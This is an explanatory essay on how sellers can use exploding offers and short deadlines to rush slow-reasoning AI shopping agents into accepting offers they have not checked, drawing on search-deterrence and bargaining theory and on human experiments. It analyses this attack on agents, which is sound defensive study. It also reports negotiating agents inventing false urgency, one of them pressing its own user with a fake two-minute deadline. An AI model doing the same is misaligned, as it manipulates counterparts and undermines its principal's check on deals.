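# Deadline pressure and exploding offers as attacks on slower-reasoning AI agents

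## How a short deadline exploits an agent that needs time to think

An AI agent in commerce is a program that uses a language model to buy, sell or negotiate for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. It searches for goods, exchanges messages with the other side, compares terms and, if authorised, commits money. The other side may also be an AI agent.

An agent that reasons slowly needs time to work through an offer's terms, and perhaps to get a rival quote or ask its principal, before it can answer well. This delay does little harm if the offer stays open meanwhile. But an *exploding offer* lapses unless the other side accepts it within a short, stated time. A seller can make that time too short for the agent to check the offer, so the agent must either accept it unchecked or lose the deal.

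Sellers have long hurried human customers, but they can set much shorter deadlines for software agents. A ten-second deadline is useless against a human purchasing manager, who could hardly read the message in that time, let alone reply. An agent can reply that fast, so the seller can set a deadline that leaves it enough time to accept the offer but too little to check it.

Agents already shop and negotiate for people, though on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office marketplace in which agents running on the company's Claude models struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, for 69 employees without going back to them for approval. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press account, describes agents negotiating supplier contracts for companies. In November 2026, OpenAI released a wallet that its agents can use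 to pay for purchases (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). But Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

### Where the time goes

An agent's *latency* is the time between receiving a message and acting on it. Latency increases when the model reasons, gathers information, or waits for its principal's approval.

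Reasoning takes time because a language model produces its text piece by piece, and many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A setting called *reasoning effort* controls how much a model reasons, and lowering it makes the model faster but may make its answers worse. An agent may also lose track of time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports simulated hiring negotiations with limits of four to six minutes. One model closed 4% of deals when it was told only the total time, and 32% when each message also showed the time left.

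To gather information, an agent depends on systems it does not run. It may have to query other sellers, read a specification, look up reviews or wait for a test result. Even an ordinary purchase can involve many details. In *When Agents Meet*, a study for the software company Salesforce by Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), buyer and seller agents bargained over a single vehicle with ten variables, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Agents also do not always know what to look up. Wahba describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and many agents failed to ask basic questions, such as whether a television would work for gaming. These errors occurred without any reported time pressure.

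Approval is likely to be the slowest step because the agent must wait for a person, who may be in a meeting or asleep. Current designs commonly require it. OpenAI's wallet requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with something like a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a published standard for purchases through shopping agents, has a similar default. According to UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the user must finalise the order by hand on a trusted screen unless the parties support an extension for delegated payment.

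That extension comes from a companion standard, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* gives it two modes. In one, the user sees the exact purchase and approves it. In the other, the user approves a set of limits in advance and the agent later signs alone. According to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects its own users to move toward delegating purchases within limits on spending, category or time period. Advance limits remove the wait for a person, but the purchase still needs checking, because a rule such as "industrial parts, up to $80" allows parts that don't fit as well as parts that do.

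An agent's *deliberation cost* is the time, money and missed opportunities it gives up to think or check. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the delay, and thinking is worthwhile only while this value is positive.

### What the other side controls

A counterpart can exploit this delay in several ways, the simplest of which is to set a short deadline. In UCP, the seller may set an expiry time for a checkout session, and the buyer's platform honours it. If the seller sets none, the session lasts six hours. An expired session does little harm by itself, because the agent can open a new one. But if the seller ties a price or discount to the session, the deadline makes it an exploding offer.

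The counterpart can also give the agent more to check by adding conditions, bundling several goods, or sending a forty-page contract where two pages would do. It can lengthen the wait for approval too. UCP lets a seller return a finished order for the buyer's review when a policy requires it, and the specification gives an order over $500 as an example. The rule exists to protect buyers and sellers, but it means the same party can set the expiry time and require a human's approval.

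A counterpart can also use *false urgency*, which means claiming that time is short when it is not, or when the counterpart set the limit only to hurry the other side. Such claims are easy to make and can work without any real deadline.

Finally, the counterpart chooses how quickly to respond. A *compute asymmetry* is a difference between two agents in model strength, speed or the amount of computation available to them. If both agents share one time limit, the buyer has less time left the longer the seller takes to answer. If each offer has its own time limit, a fast seller can issue a new offer, with new terms, before a slower buyer has finished considering the last one. A seller often has a further advantage that does not depend on computation, because it already knows its own goods and has nothing to look up.

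### A worked example

A buyer's agent wants a machine part. The seller asks $80 for a part that cost it $50. With probability 0.7, the part suits the buyer's machine and is worth $100 to the buyer. Otherwise it suits the machine badly and is worth $40. A free check reveals which in 60 seconds.

Each party's *surplus* is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. Its *outside option* is what it gets if it makes no deal with this counterpart, which is zero here for both sides.

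If the offer stays open for a minute, the buyer checks the part and buys it only if it is good. It gains $20 seven times in ten, so it expects to gain 0.7 × $20 = $14 on average. The seller makes $30 on each sale, so it expects to make 0.7 × $30 = $21 on average.

Now the seller lets the offer expire after 10 seconds. The buyer no longer has time to check the part, so it has to decide based on the average value, which is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = $82. This is the buyer's *reservation value*, the worst terms an agent should accept given its outside option. An unchecked part is worth buying at any price up to $82. The seller asks $80, so the buyer accepts and expects to gain $2. The seller now sells every time and earns $30.

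Compared with the open offer, the buyer loses $12 and the seller gains $9. The $3 difference is wasted on bad parts. Three times in ten the part is bad, and each bad part wastes $10 because it costs $50 to supply but is worth only $40 to the buyer.

If good parts are a little rarer, with a probability of 0.6, the average part is worth $76, and a buyer who accepts at $80 without checking loses $4 on average. A careful buyer therefore refuses, and the seller loses the $18 that an open offer would have brought in.

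| Chance of a good part | What the buyer does | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Checks, buys only a good part | $14 | $21 | $35 |
| 0.7 | Accepts unchecked | $2 | $30 | $32 |
| 0.7 | Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.6 | Checks, buys only a good part | $12 | $18 | $30 |
| 0.6 | Accepts unchecked | −$4 | $30 | $26 |
| 0.6 | Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In general, if *p* is the chance of a good part, accepting unchecked is worth 60*p* − 40 dollars to the buyer, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds. Above that point, the seller gains 30(1 − *p*) from the deadline, the buyer loses 40(1 − *p*), and the difference of 10(1 − *p*) is wasted. The seller therefore gains most when the goods are just good enough for a rational buyer to take the risk. A better outside option protects the buyer. At *p* = 0.7, an alternative worth more than $2 makes refusal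 the right choice. This gives a seller a reason to set the deadline before rival quotes can arrive, which economists study as search deterrence.

All of this assumes that the buyer calculates its expected gain correctly. Suppose instead that a share *q* of buyers accept without checking and the rest refuse. The seller then expects 30*q* from each hurried offer and 30*p* from each open one, so the deadline earns it more whenever *q* is larger than *p*. Even when only 60% of parts are good, the seller gains from the deadline if more than 60% of buyers accept without checking. *First-proposal bias*, the tendency to accept the first offer received without waiting for others, would raise *q*. *Default refusal*, a fixed rule of declining any offer that the agent cannot check before it expires, would reduce *q* to zero, but the buyer would give up the $2 it could expect from a hurried offer when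 70% of parts are good.

The example also fixes the price at $80, and the result depends on this. If the seller could name any price and the buyer had nowhere else to go, the seller would do better to allow the check and charge just under $100. It would then earn an expected $35, compared with at most $32 from a buyer who hasn't checked and will pay no more than $82. Rushing the buyer works better when something, such as a published list price or a competitor, keeps the price below about $96.

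### Honest and exploitative deadlines

Sellers set many short deadlines because delay could lose them money, not to prevent the buyer from checking the offer. Fish spoils, and another buyer who is waiting may leave. The price of a flight or a currency moves while the buyer deliberates, and a seller that holds its quote open carries the risk. The seller faces these losses whether or not the buyer uses the time to check.

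In the example, keeping the part on offer for the full minute might cost the seller *h* dollars. The buyer and seller together would then get 35 − *h* dollars with a check and $32 without one. If *h* is more than 3, the quick sale is better for the pair, although the buyer still bears the risk of a bad part. The seller can then afford to offer a discount for a quick answer. At a price of $68, the buyer expects $14 without a check, the same as it would have expected with one, and the seller earns $18, more than the 21 − *h* dollars it would get by waiting. A real discount for a quick answer is therefore some evidence that the hurry is real, provided the buyer knows the ordinary price.

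If *h* is zero, the seller still prefers the 10-second limit at $80, because $30 is more than $21. But all of its gain then comes from parts the buyer would have rejected after checking them. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the seller would still want the deadline if the buyer could check instantly. The fishmonger would, but the seller of the machine part would not.

The second kind of deadline is an attack because it uses the other agent's known latency to get it to accept bad offers that it would have rejected if it had been able to check them. The seller can do this without lying, by stating the deadline truthfully and withdrawing the offer when it passes.

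The deadline harms the buyer only by comparison with an offer that stays open. Nobody owes the buyer time to think, and at 0.7 the buyer is still $2 better off than with no offer, so one can object that this is ordinary hard bargaining. The comparison with an open offer seems fair when holding the offer open costs the seller nothing, because the deadline then reduces the total gain and serves only to redistribute what remains. The comparison is weaker when that cost, *h*, is substantial, and sellers will often set real deadlines both to avoid the cost and to get a larger share.

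An agent in a negotiation may not be able to tell real pressure from invented pressure, because a counterpart can say "another buyer is waiting" whether or not the buyer exists. Language-model agents sometimes invent such pressure. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations and counted "unsupported urgency" as a form of misbehaviour. In one negotiation, an agent threatened to turn to other prospective buyers in a game that had none. Invented pressure on the counterpart was rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of negotiations on average. In another negotiation, an agent told its own user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. This false deadline matters because it came from the user's own agent, at the step that is supposed to catch a bad deal.

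## Why sellers make offers that expire

In the machine-part example, the deadline stopped the buyer from inspecting the goods. A deadline can also hurt a buyer that knows what the goods are worth to it, by leaving no time to find out what other sellers offer. Much of the economic work on exploding offers is about this second effect, called search deterrence.

### What a buyer loses when it cannot come back

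Suppose a buyer's agent has one offer and can try one other seller. Trying that seller costs $1 in time and fees. The second offer would give the agent a surplus between $0 and $18, with every amount equally likely.

If the first offer expires when the agent leaves, searching gives the agent an average surplus of $9, or $8 after the $1 search cost. The agent should therefore accept any first offer that gives it a surplus of at least $8.

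If the first offer stays open, the agent can search and still accept it later, so it has more reason to search. If the first offer gives a surplus of *x*, the rival beats it with probability (18 − *x*)/18, and when it does, the average improvement is (18 − *x*)/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected improvement of (18 − *x*)²/36, which equals the $1 search cost when *x* is $12. The agent should search before deciding if *x* is below $12 and buy at once if it is $12 or more.

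Taking away the right to return thus lowers the surplus that secures an immediate sale from $12 to $8. If the product is worth $30 to the buyer, the seller can charge $22 instead of $18 and still get an immediate yes. (An agent with first-proposal bias might settle for even less.)

An exploding offer wins the seller some sales but loses it others. A buyer whose surplus from the first offer would be $10 buys immediately if the offer is exploding. If the offer is open, this buyer searches and comes back only if the rival is worse, which happens 56% of the time. A buyer whose surplus would be only $6 refuses an exploding offer and never returns, but would come back to an open one a third of the time. Both buyers are worse off with an exploding offer than with an open one, the first by 78 cents on average and the second by $1.

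### Exploding offers, discounts and deposits

Armstrong and Zhou's *Search Deterrence* (2016) bases a model of sales tactics on this stopping rule. A buyer learns on the first visit how much it values the seller's product, but must leave, at a cost, to discover its outside option. The seller chooses how difficult to make returning. This requires the seller to recognise returning customers, which a landlord or an insurer can do but a supermarket generally can't. A software agent able to ask again under a new identity would therefore regain its right to return.

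An earlier version, Armstrong and Zhou (2013), also titled *Search Deterrence*, collects real cases. Some judges have made law clerks exploding offers that lapsed before the phone call ended. Other sellers let customers come back later but charge them for it. One landlord offers a *buy-now discount*, asking $900 a month but accepting $850 from a tenant who agrees immediately. A kitchen company asks for a £50 deposit to hold its price for a customer who wants time to think.

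An exploding offer wins immediate sales from fairly keen buyers who would otherwise have searched elsewhere, but loses lukewarm buyers who would have come back. It is more profitable than an open offer if high valuations are more common than low ones (in the model's terms, if the demand curve is concave). If low valuations are more common, an open offer is at least as profitable.

Discounts and deposits are profitable under a milder condition, which roughly rules out a long tail of extremely keen buyers. Customers who come back have usually found nothing better, so a somewhat higher price won't drive many of them away. A seller who offers a buy-now discount can therefore charge returning customers more. The discount also discourages search, because losing a $2 discount affects a buyer's decision in the same way as a $2 increase in the cost of searching. With a deposit, the seller instead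 collects money from customers who reserve the product and then buy elsewhere. A deposit equal to the whole price would amount to an exploding offer.

Armstrong and Zhou compare the tactics in an example that fits the numbers above. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value the product at any amount from $0 to $18, the product costs the seller nothing to supply, and it competes with the same uncertain rival. The seller's best price for an immediate sale is then $5 under every tactic.

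| Tactic | Terms for buying later | Customers who buy at once | Seller's profit, against an open offer | Buyers' surplus, against an open offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open offer | $5 | 20% | – | – |
| Exploding offer | None | 100% | Same | About 6% lower |
| Buy-now discount | About $7.20 | About 70% | About 13% higher | About 2% lower |
| Deposit | $5, including about $1.50 paid in advance | About 50% | About 13% higher | About 4% lower |

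Here keen and lukewarm buyers are equally common, so the seller's gains and losses from the exploding offer cancel out, but the offer still hurts buyers the most. If a seller can commit to its terms in advance, some buy-now discount always earns more than an exploding offer in this model.

### When the seller cannot promise a price

Exploding offers make more sense when the seller cannot commit in advance to the price it will charge a customer who leaves and later returns. Returning reveals that the customer's search went badly, so the seller can charge more.

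Sales to returning customers can disappear completely. If coming back costs the customer 50 cents and it expects to pay $10, it will return only if buying at $10 beats its alternative by more than 50 cents. By the time it returns, it has already spent the 50 cents, so the seller can ask for $10.40 and still make the sale. A rational customer foresees this and expects $10.40, but then the seller can go higher again. The same reasoning rules out every expected price except one so high that nobody returns. Armstrong and Zhou summarize the outcome by saying it "is as if the seller must make an exploding offer". The seller doesn't need to set a deadline, because the customer knows that leaving means losing the offer.

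The argument holds if returning takes any effort or expense, however small, so it can still apply to fast, cheap software. If returning takes none, some customers come back. In the example, the seller then charges about $4.50 at first and about $5.15 later, and buyers do very slightly better than with an open offer.

A price label also prevents the unravelling if the sales assistant isn't allowed to charge more than the label shows. The seller will charge returning customers the full label price, but those customers know they won't have to pay more than that. A checkout session could do the same for an AI agent if the seller had to honour its price until the session expired.

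### When every seller does it

Armstrong and Zhou also consider two competing sellers that can both discourage search, instead of one seller with a passive rival. If both start with open offers, either can gain by switching alone to a buy-now discount, a deposit or, if demand is concave, an exploding offer. Once both have switched, buyers compare less and prices tend to rise. More buyers end up with a product that suits them poorly, and some buy nothing.

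The sellers can lose from this too. In the version with evenly spread valuations, exploding offers from both sellers raise prices but reduce their combined profit. Deposits also reduce it. Buy-now discounts increase it only when customers can search easily, because otherwise the higher prices put off too many of them. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma: each prefers to use the tactic whatever the other does, but both would often be better off if neither could.

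Exploding offers do the most damage when search takes almost no time or effort. In that case, about 40% of customers in the model buy from the first seller without visiting the second, while hardly anyone does so when offers stay open. This result seems the most relevant part of the model for shopping agents, which are supposed to make comparison easy, although Armstrong and Zhou were writing about human customers.

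### When a longer deadline is better

A generous deadline helps the party making the offer in one way, because someone with a good offer in hand can be choosier about the others. Zorc and Tsetlin call this "acceptance deterrence" in *Deadlines, Offer Timing, and the Search for Alternatives*. An employer that leaves a job offer open for a month may keep the candidate from taking a mediocre job in the second week.

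In most versions of their model, this advantage is too small to justify giving the recipient more time to search. Zorc and Tsetlin explain in *Delay Your Offer, Not Your Deadline*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers, that people tend to use all the time they get and then take the best offer they have found. A longer deadline can benefit whoever makes the offer when very good alternatives are likely to appear late in the search, because a recipient who already has an offer can more easily turn down weaker alternatives and wait for a very good one.

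The usual advice to sellers is to wait and then make an exploding offer, one with a very short deadline. A buyer who gets such an offer at the start would have to give up its whole search to accept, so it will probably refuse. Near the end, it has little of the search left to give up. A seller that could tell how far a buyer's agent had got with its search would therefore know when to make the offer.

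The best deadline depends on the details, however. In *Exploding Offers*, Lippman and Mamer studied a buyer trying to buy an asset from an owner who may receive other bids. They concluded that "almost anything can occur" in the buyer's choice.

### How people set and answer short deadlines

These models assume that the recipient calculates correctly and cares only about the result. Experiments with people give a mixed picture on both points.

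Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin (2009), in *Ultimatum Deadlines*, tested how well people judge deadlines. A proposer made a fixed offer and chose only its deadline. A responder saw a random sequence of alternatives and had to accept or reject the offer when the deadline came. A later deadline left fewer alternatives to wait for, so a rational responder had a *shortest acceptable deadline* and would reject an offer that expired sooner. A proposer who knew this point should have set the deadline there.

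On average, the shortest deadline that responders would accept was the one that maximised their expected earnings, though responders varied widely, as Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) point out in their review of the experiment in *Take it or leave it*. Proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. A proposer who is unsure of the responder's situation should usually allow more time, because a deadline slightly too early loses the deal, while a slightly late one gives the responder a few more chances to find something better. Each person played only once, so they had no chance to learn.

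Sugden and colleagues describe a study by Huck and Wallace in which people bought from two computerised shops. The buyers searched too much when both shops kept their prices open, and too little when the first shop's offer expired. However, many apparently did not realise that the first shop might quote a lower price on a second visit, so some of the effect may come from a misunderstanding.

Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang found the opposite in *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets* (2018). They built a laboratory market, based on the two-seller model, in which sellers would earn most by making exploding offers. Human buyers who departed from the best strategy were three times more likely to wrongly reject such an offer than to wrongly accept one. Sugden and colleagues report Brown and colleagues' view that a hurried person's first instinct is to "run from the offer and search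 further". The buyers who wrongly rejected offers tended to score lower on a test of reflective thinking, and buyers did not complain of unfairness in the exit survey, which supports this view.

Sugden and colleagues then separated the effect of hurry from that of losing alternatives. Each participant completed 30 shopping tasks with a budget of ten points per task, and could convert unspent points into money. In each task, six prices appeared one after another. In half the tasks, one of the first three was available only until the next price appeared, either 4 or 12 seconds later. The researchers expected people to accept the expiring offer more often when they had less time.

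People chose the expiring offer less often when they had less time to decide. According to the University of East Anglia, where two of the researchers worked, extending the window from 4 to 12 seconds raised the probability of choosing it by 13%. People often preferred a certain price to the gamble of waiting, and more strongly than when they faced an equivalent choice between lotteries. Sugden concluded that firms benefit from such offers mainly because they prevent comparison, rather than because people decide less rationally under time pressure.

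At least in this simple task, shortening the time made people less likely to accept. That matters for the machine-part example, where the seller gained only if enough buyers accepted without checking. We can't infer from this result what a language model would do, since a model that has to answer sooner may fail in a different way.

### Punishment, and whether software would punish

An exploding offer can also hurt the proposer after the other side accepts it. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment by Lau, Bearden and Tsetlin in which 102 MBA students played employers and job candidates. The employer could make an exploding offer or an extended one, and either was worth 80 euros to each side if accepted. The candidate had a 50% chance of getting a second offer worth 200 euros, and could wait to see whether it came before answering an extended offer but not an exploding one. After accepting,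 the candidate had to either add 40 euros to the employer's payoff or subtract 40 from it, at no personal cost.

In the first study, MBA students playing candidates punished 55% of exploding offers and 10% of extended ones, and only 32% of them accepted an exploding offer. In a second study, members of the general public punished 39% and 6%. Employers still made exploding offers 39% of the time in the first study and 55% in the second. Players who made exploding offers tended to say they would accept one themselves, and they seem to have assumed that others would too.

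Resentment explains only part of the employers' losses. A candidate who refused the exploding offer could expect 0.5 × 200 = 100 euros, more than the 80 offered, so someone who cared only about average earnings would have refused even without resentment.

The reported rates allow a rough estimate of why exploding offers earned employers less. If candidates with extended offers took the better job whenever it appeared, an extended offer succeeded half the time and earned the employer an average of 40 euros before any reward or punishment, compared with about 26 for an exploding offer. After rewards and punishments, the averages were about 56 and 24. Refusals therefore account for about 14 euros of the 32-euro gap, and rewards and punishments account for the other 18 or so. Most of that 18 comes from rewards that employers missed by making exploding offers, since candidates rewarded nine out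 of ten employers who had given them time.

A software agent that maximised its principal's earnings would have refused every one of these exploding offers, so the employer would have done even worse. But if the offer had been worth 110 euros to the candidate, the agent would have accepted it every time and would have had nothing to gain from punishing the employer. The same offer with an extended deadline would have succeeded only half the time. Against such an agent, a short deadline backfires when the terms are too poor or the offer comes too early, and a seller can correct both mistakes.

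Language-model agents may not punish pushy sellers the way people do. They might imitate human resentment, since they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of complaints about pushy salespeople. But an agent that buys one part and moves on has almost no opportunity to retaliate, whereas an employee who feels pushed into a job has years in which to work less hard. If the agent reports how the sale went, its principal may be able to return the goods or avoid the seller in future. A company could also instruct its agents to penalise sellers that rush them.

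Sellers may also hold back less when they deal with software. In Brown and colleagues' market, human sellers were reluctant to use exploding offers against human buyers, even though these offers were the most profitable strategy. *Exploding Offers with Experimental Consumer Goods* (Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that sellers used them too rarely even after allowing for buyers' tendency to refuse. The sellers' survey answers were consistent with concern for their customers. Sellers were less reluctant when the buyers were computer programs.

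## Who concedes when a negotiation has a final deadline

Someone who receives an exploding offer can only accept or refuse it. In many other negotiations, the recipient can also make a counteroffer, and the two sides exchange proposals until they agree or run out of time. How long each side should hold out depends on how much it loses by waiting, who can make the last offer, and what each side knows about the other's deadline.

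This section reuses the machine part example, except that the buyer now knows the part suits its machine. The part is worth $100 to the buyer and cost the seller $50, so a sale creates a surplus of $50. The price determines how the buyer and seller divide that surplus.

### Patience as bargaining power

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies bargaining with no final deadline. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. The other player either accepts the proposal, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next one. The players have a reason to agree only because waiting leaves them worse off.

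A *discount factor* expresses this cost as the value today of a dollar received one round later. Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.8, so the buyer is less patient. Let *x* be the share the seller gets when it proposes, and *y* the share the buyer gets when it proposes. If the buyer refuses, it can get *y* a round later, which is worth 0.8*y* now. The seller therefore has to give the buyer 0.8*y* and keeps *x* = 1 − 0.8*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − 0.9*x*. Solving the two equations gives *x* = 0.714. In general, if δ₁ is the discount factor of the player who proposes first and δ₂ is the other player's, the first proposer gets

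(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

In the example, the seller gets $35.71 of the $50 and the buyer $14.29. If the buyer had gone first, it would have got $17.86, still much less than half. If both players had a discount factor of 0.9, they would divide the money almost equally: $26.32 for the first proposer and $23.68 for the other. In each case they agree at once, because both can work out what refusing would lead to.

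Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for every round, as an agent does when it pays for computation. The first proposer gets the whole sum if its cost is lower than the other player's, even by one cent. A buyer that pays two cents a round will give up two cents to avoid another round, while a seller that pays one cent will give up only one. Each pair of rounds that the players look ahead therefore moves another cent to the seller, and because there is no last round, this continues until the buyer has nothing left.

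The same equations show why latency could matter. Suppose both sides lose equally from each second of delay, but the buyer needs 60 seconds to prepare a counter-offer and the seller needs 10. A refusal by the buyer then delays the deal six times as long as a refusal by the seller. If the loss per second is very small, the seller gets about 60/70 of the $50, or $43. That share depends only on the ratio of the two response times, so it holds however small the loss is. But the result assumes that both sides calculate perfectly over an endless future, and real agents are unlikely to fight over fractions of a cent.

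### The advantage of the last offer

A final deadline favors whichever side makes the last offer. If that is the seller, it can ask for $99.99, and a buyer that values the item at $100 and cares only about money will accept, because gaining one cent is better than gaining nothing.

Earlier offers depend on what would happen in the last round, so the players can work backwards from it. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller proposes first. If there are two rounds, the buyer will make the last offer and take the full $50. That is worth $45 to the buyer in the first round, so the seller has to offer $45 at the start and keeps $5.

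| Number of rounds | Who would make the last offer | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | $50.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | Buyer | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| 3 | Seller | $45.50 | $4.50 |
| 4 | Buyer | $9.05 | $40.95 |
| 10 | Buyer | $17.14 | $32.86 |
| 11 | Seller | $34.57 | $15.43 |
| No limit | Nobody | $26.32 | $23.68 |

When a negotiation has few rounds, the player entitled to make the last offer gets most of the surplus, even though the players agree in the first round. This advantage fades as the number of rounds grows, and the division approaches the one in Rubinstein's model.

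When a clock rather than a fixed number of rounds ends the negotiation, the faster agent can often make the last offer. If the buyer needs a minute to prepare a counter-offer but can accept in a second, the seller can send its final terms 30 seconds before the end. The buyer then has time to accept but not to counter, so the final terms are in effect an exploding offer.

The side without the last offer can do better if the two sides are bargaining over several issues and have different priorities. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) gives an example with two issues and two rounds, in which everything loses half its value after the first round. Agent A proposes first and values the issues at 1 and 2. Agent B would make the last offer and values them at 5 and 1. If B waited, it could take everything in the second round, when both issues together would be worth 3 to it. A can match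 this in the first round by giving B three fifths of the first issue. A then keeps the rest, worth 2.4 to it out of a possible 3. If B had the same priorities as A, A could keep only 1.5.

But A may not know B's priorities. In the example, A thinks there is a 90% chance that B cares mostly about the first issue. An offer designed for that case earns A an average of 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, more than the 1.5 it could get from an offer that B would accept in either case, so A takes a 10% risk of refusal. Finding such trades also takes time, so they are harder to use when the other side is hurrying the agent.

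### When neither side knows the other's deadline

The calculations so far assume that both players know when the negotiation will end. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied automated agents with firm, private deadlines. The agents divide a surplus of known size. Each knows how likely the other's possible deadlines are, but not the actual deadline. They can make and accept offers at any time, in any order.

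Sandholm and Vulkan proved that two rational agents will never agree to share the surplus. Both will wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that has reached it gives everything to the other. An agent that offers to share reveals that its deadline is probably close, so the other agent does better to wait. If the other agent accepts, that suggests its own deadline was close too, and the agent that made the offer should have waited.

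A simplified case shows why the agents cannot compromise. Suppose each agent's deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next hour, and they can split the surplus evenly now if both agree. An agent whose deadline is 50 minutes away has a five-in-six chance of outlasting the other and taking everything, so it refuses half, as does every agent with more than 30 minutes left.

Only agents with 30 minutes or less might still agree to a split. But an agent with 25 minutes can reason that a split will happen only if the other side also has 30 minutes or less. It has a five-in-six chance of outlasting such an opponent, so it refuses too. By the same reasoning, every agent with more than 15 minutes refuses, then every agent with more than seven and a half, and so on until no agent is willing to split.

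Being more cautious doesn't help. A risk-averse agent might refuse half only if it had at least an 80% chance of getting everything. Each step would then eliminate a fifth of the remaining range instead of half, so the process would take longer but end in the same place. This fits Sandholm and Vulkan's finding that, in most cases, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on its attitude to risk or on how much it discounts the future. The outcome here depends on the deadline and hardly at all on patience, which decided the outcome in Rubinstein's game.

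In the one-hour case, a buyer with ten minutes has a one-in-six chance of outlasting the seller, so it expects about $8 of the $50. Slow checking makes its position worse. If the buyer needs five minutes to get its principal's approval, it has to reach a deal within the first five minutes, so it expects only about $4.

In theory, losing track of time can also give a negotiator bargaining power. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) analyses a negotiation in which the side that makes the offers knows when the deadline has arrived, but the side that answers them does not. In one equilibrium, the proposer keeps making the offer it prefers until the last period, and only then considers the offer that the respondent prefers. Because the respondent doesn't know how late it is, it can reasonably refuse the poor offers and hope for the better one. But this respondent reasons perfectly about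 its own confusion, whereas a language model that loses track of time might simply miss the deadline, as may have happened in the hiring negotiations described earlier.

### When it helps to reveal a deadline

Moore, a psychologist who studies negotiation, argued in two 2004 papers, *The Unexpected Benefits of Final Deadlines in Negotiation* and *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy*, that a buyer with an early deadline does better to reveal it than to hide it for fear that the seller will exploit it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports in *Famous Negotiations Cases* that Moore asked people to predict how a deadline would affect a negotiation. Even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them and help the other side, because they thought about the pressure on themselves and overlooked the same pressure on their counterpart.

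According to the Program on Negotiation, negotiators tend to do better when they credibly reveal a final deadline. Both sides then try to finish in time, which makes a failed negotiation less likely. The other side also concedes sooner because it knows it can gain nothing by stalling.

This is compatible with Sandholm and Vulkan's result. If the buyer has to leave at noon, the seller also loses the sale at noon, but a seller that doesn't know this has no reason to concede. Only the buyer knows that the last moment has come, so only the buyer concedes. If the seller knows about the deadline, both sides have $50 at stake at noon and neither can expect to outlast the other. The early deadline is therefore so costly partly because it is secret.

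An early deadline helps a buyer only if the seller believes it. If announcing one brought better terms, buyers with plenty of time would announce one too, and sellers would stop believing them. The owners of America's National Basketball Association teams made their deadline credible by committing to it in public. They had locked the players out in the summer of 1998, and after months of stalemate they announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the two sides agreed by January 7, 1999. The date itself meant little, but on January 6 the players accepted terms that strongly favoured the owners. A software agent might get a similar effect from a deadline that the other side can check, such as the closing time of a marketplace.

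Revealing a deadline also helps less if it binds only one side. According to *Tik tok tactics*, from the business school Esade, a final deadline leaves everyone involved worse off if they fail to agree. But a seller with one part and several interested buyers loses little when one of them has to leave. Hurkens and Vulkan (2015) modelled a market of this kind, in which traders with different deadlines meet in random pairs and each leaves when it makes a deal or runs out of time. A trader whose partner runs out of time can still find another. In such a market, a buyer that reveals its deadline may mainly be showing the seller how weak the buyer's position is.

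*Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that gave some negotiators better alternatives than others. Negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives were good or bad. There is reason for caution about this evidence. Moore has stated that Gino, Moore's co-author on the 2008 paper *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, collected and analysed the data for that study, and other researchers have alleged that data in several of Gino's other papers were fabricated, which Gino denies. The materials and data for the 2008 study are public.

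### How people behave as time runs out

People often leave agreement until the end. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, found that agreements in their laboratory negotiations clustered in the final seconds. Changes to the experiment affected the terms of the agreements much more than they affected this clustering. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites later experiments in which most agreements also came in the last seconds. Williams (1983) found a similar pattern in one sample of lawsuits, where 70% of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

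The theory predicts some of this delay, since a negotiator who waits may get to make the last offer or learn that the other side has to leave first. But people who agree at the last second usually share the surplus, whereas Sandholm and Vulkan's agents never do.

People are also more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement under high time pressure than under low, according to *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), which combined the results of many experiments. Time pressure affected negotiators' strategies more when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple. It affected them less when the opponent was inflexible and bargained hard, so a seller that refuses to move may gain less from a deadline than one that seems willing to compromise.

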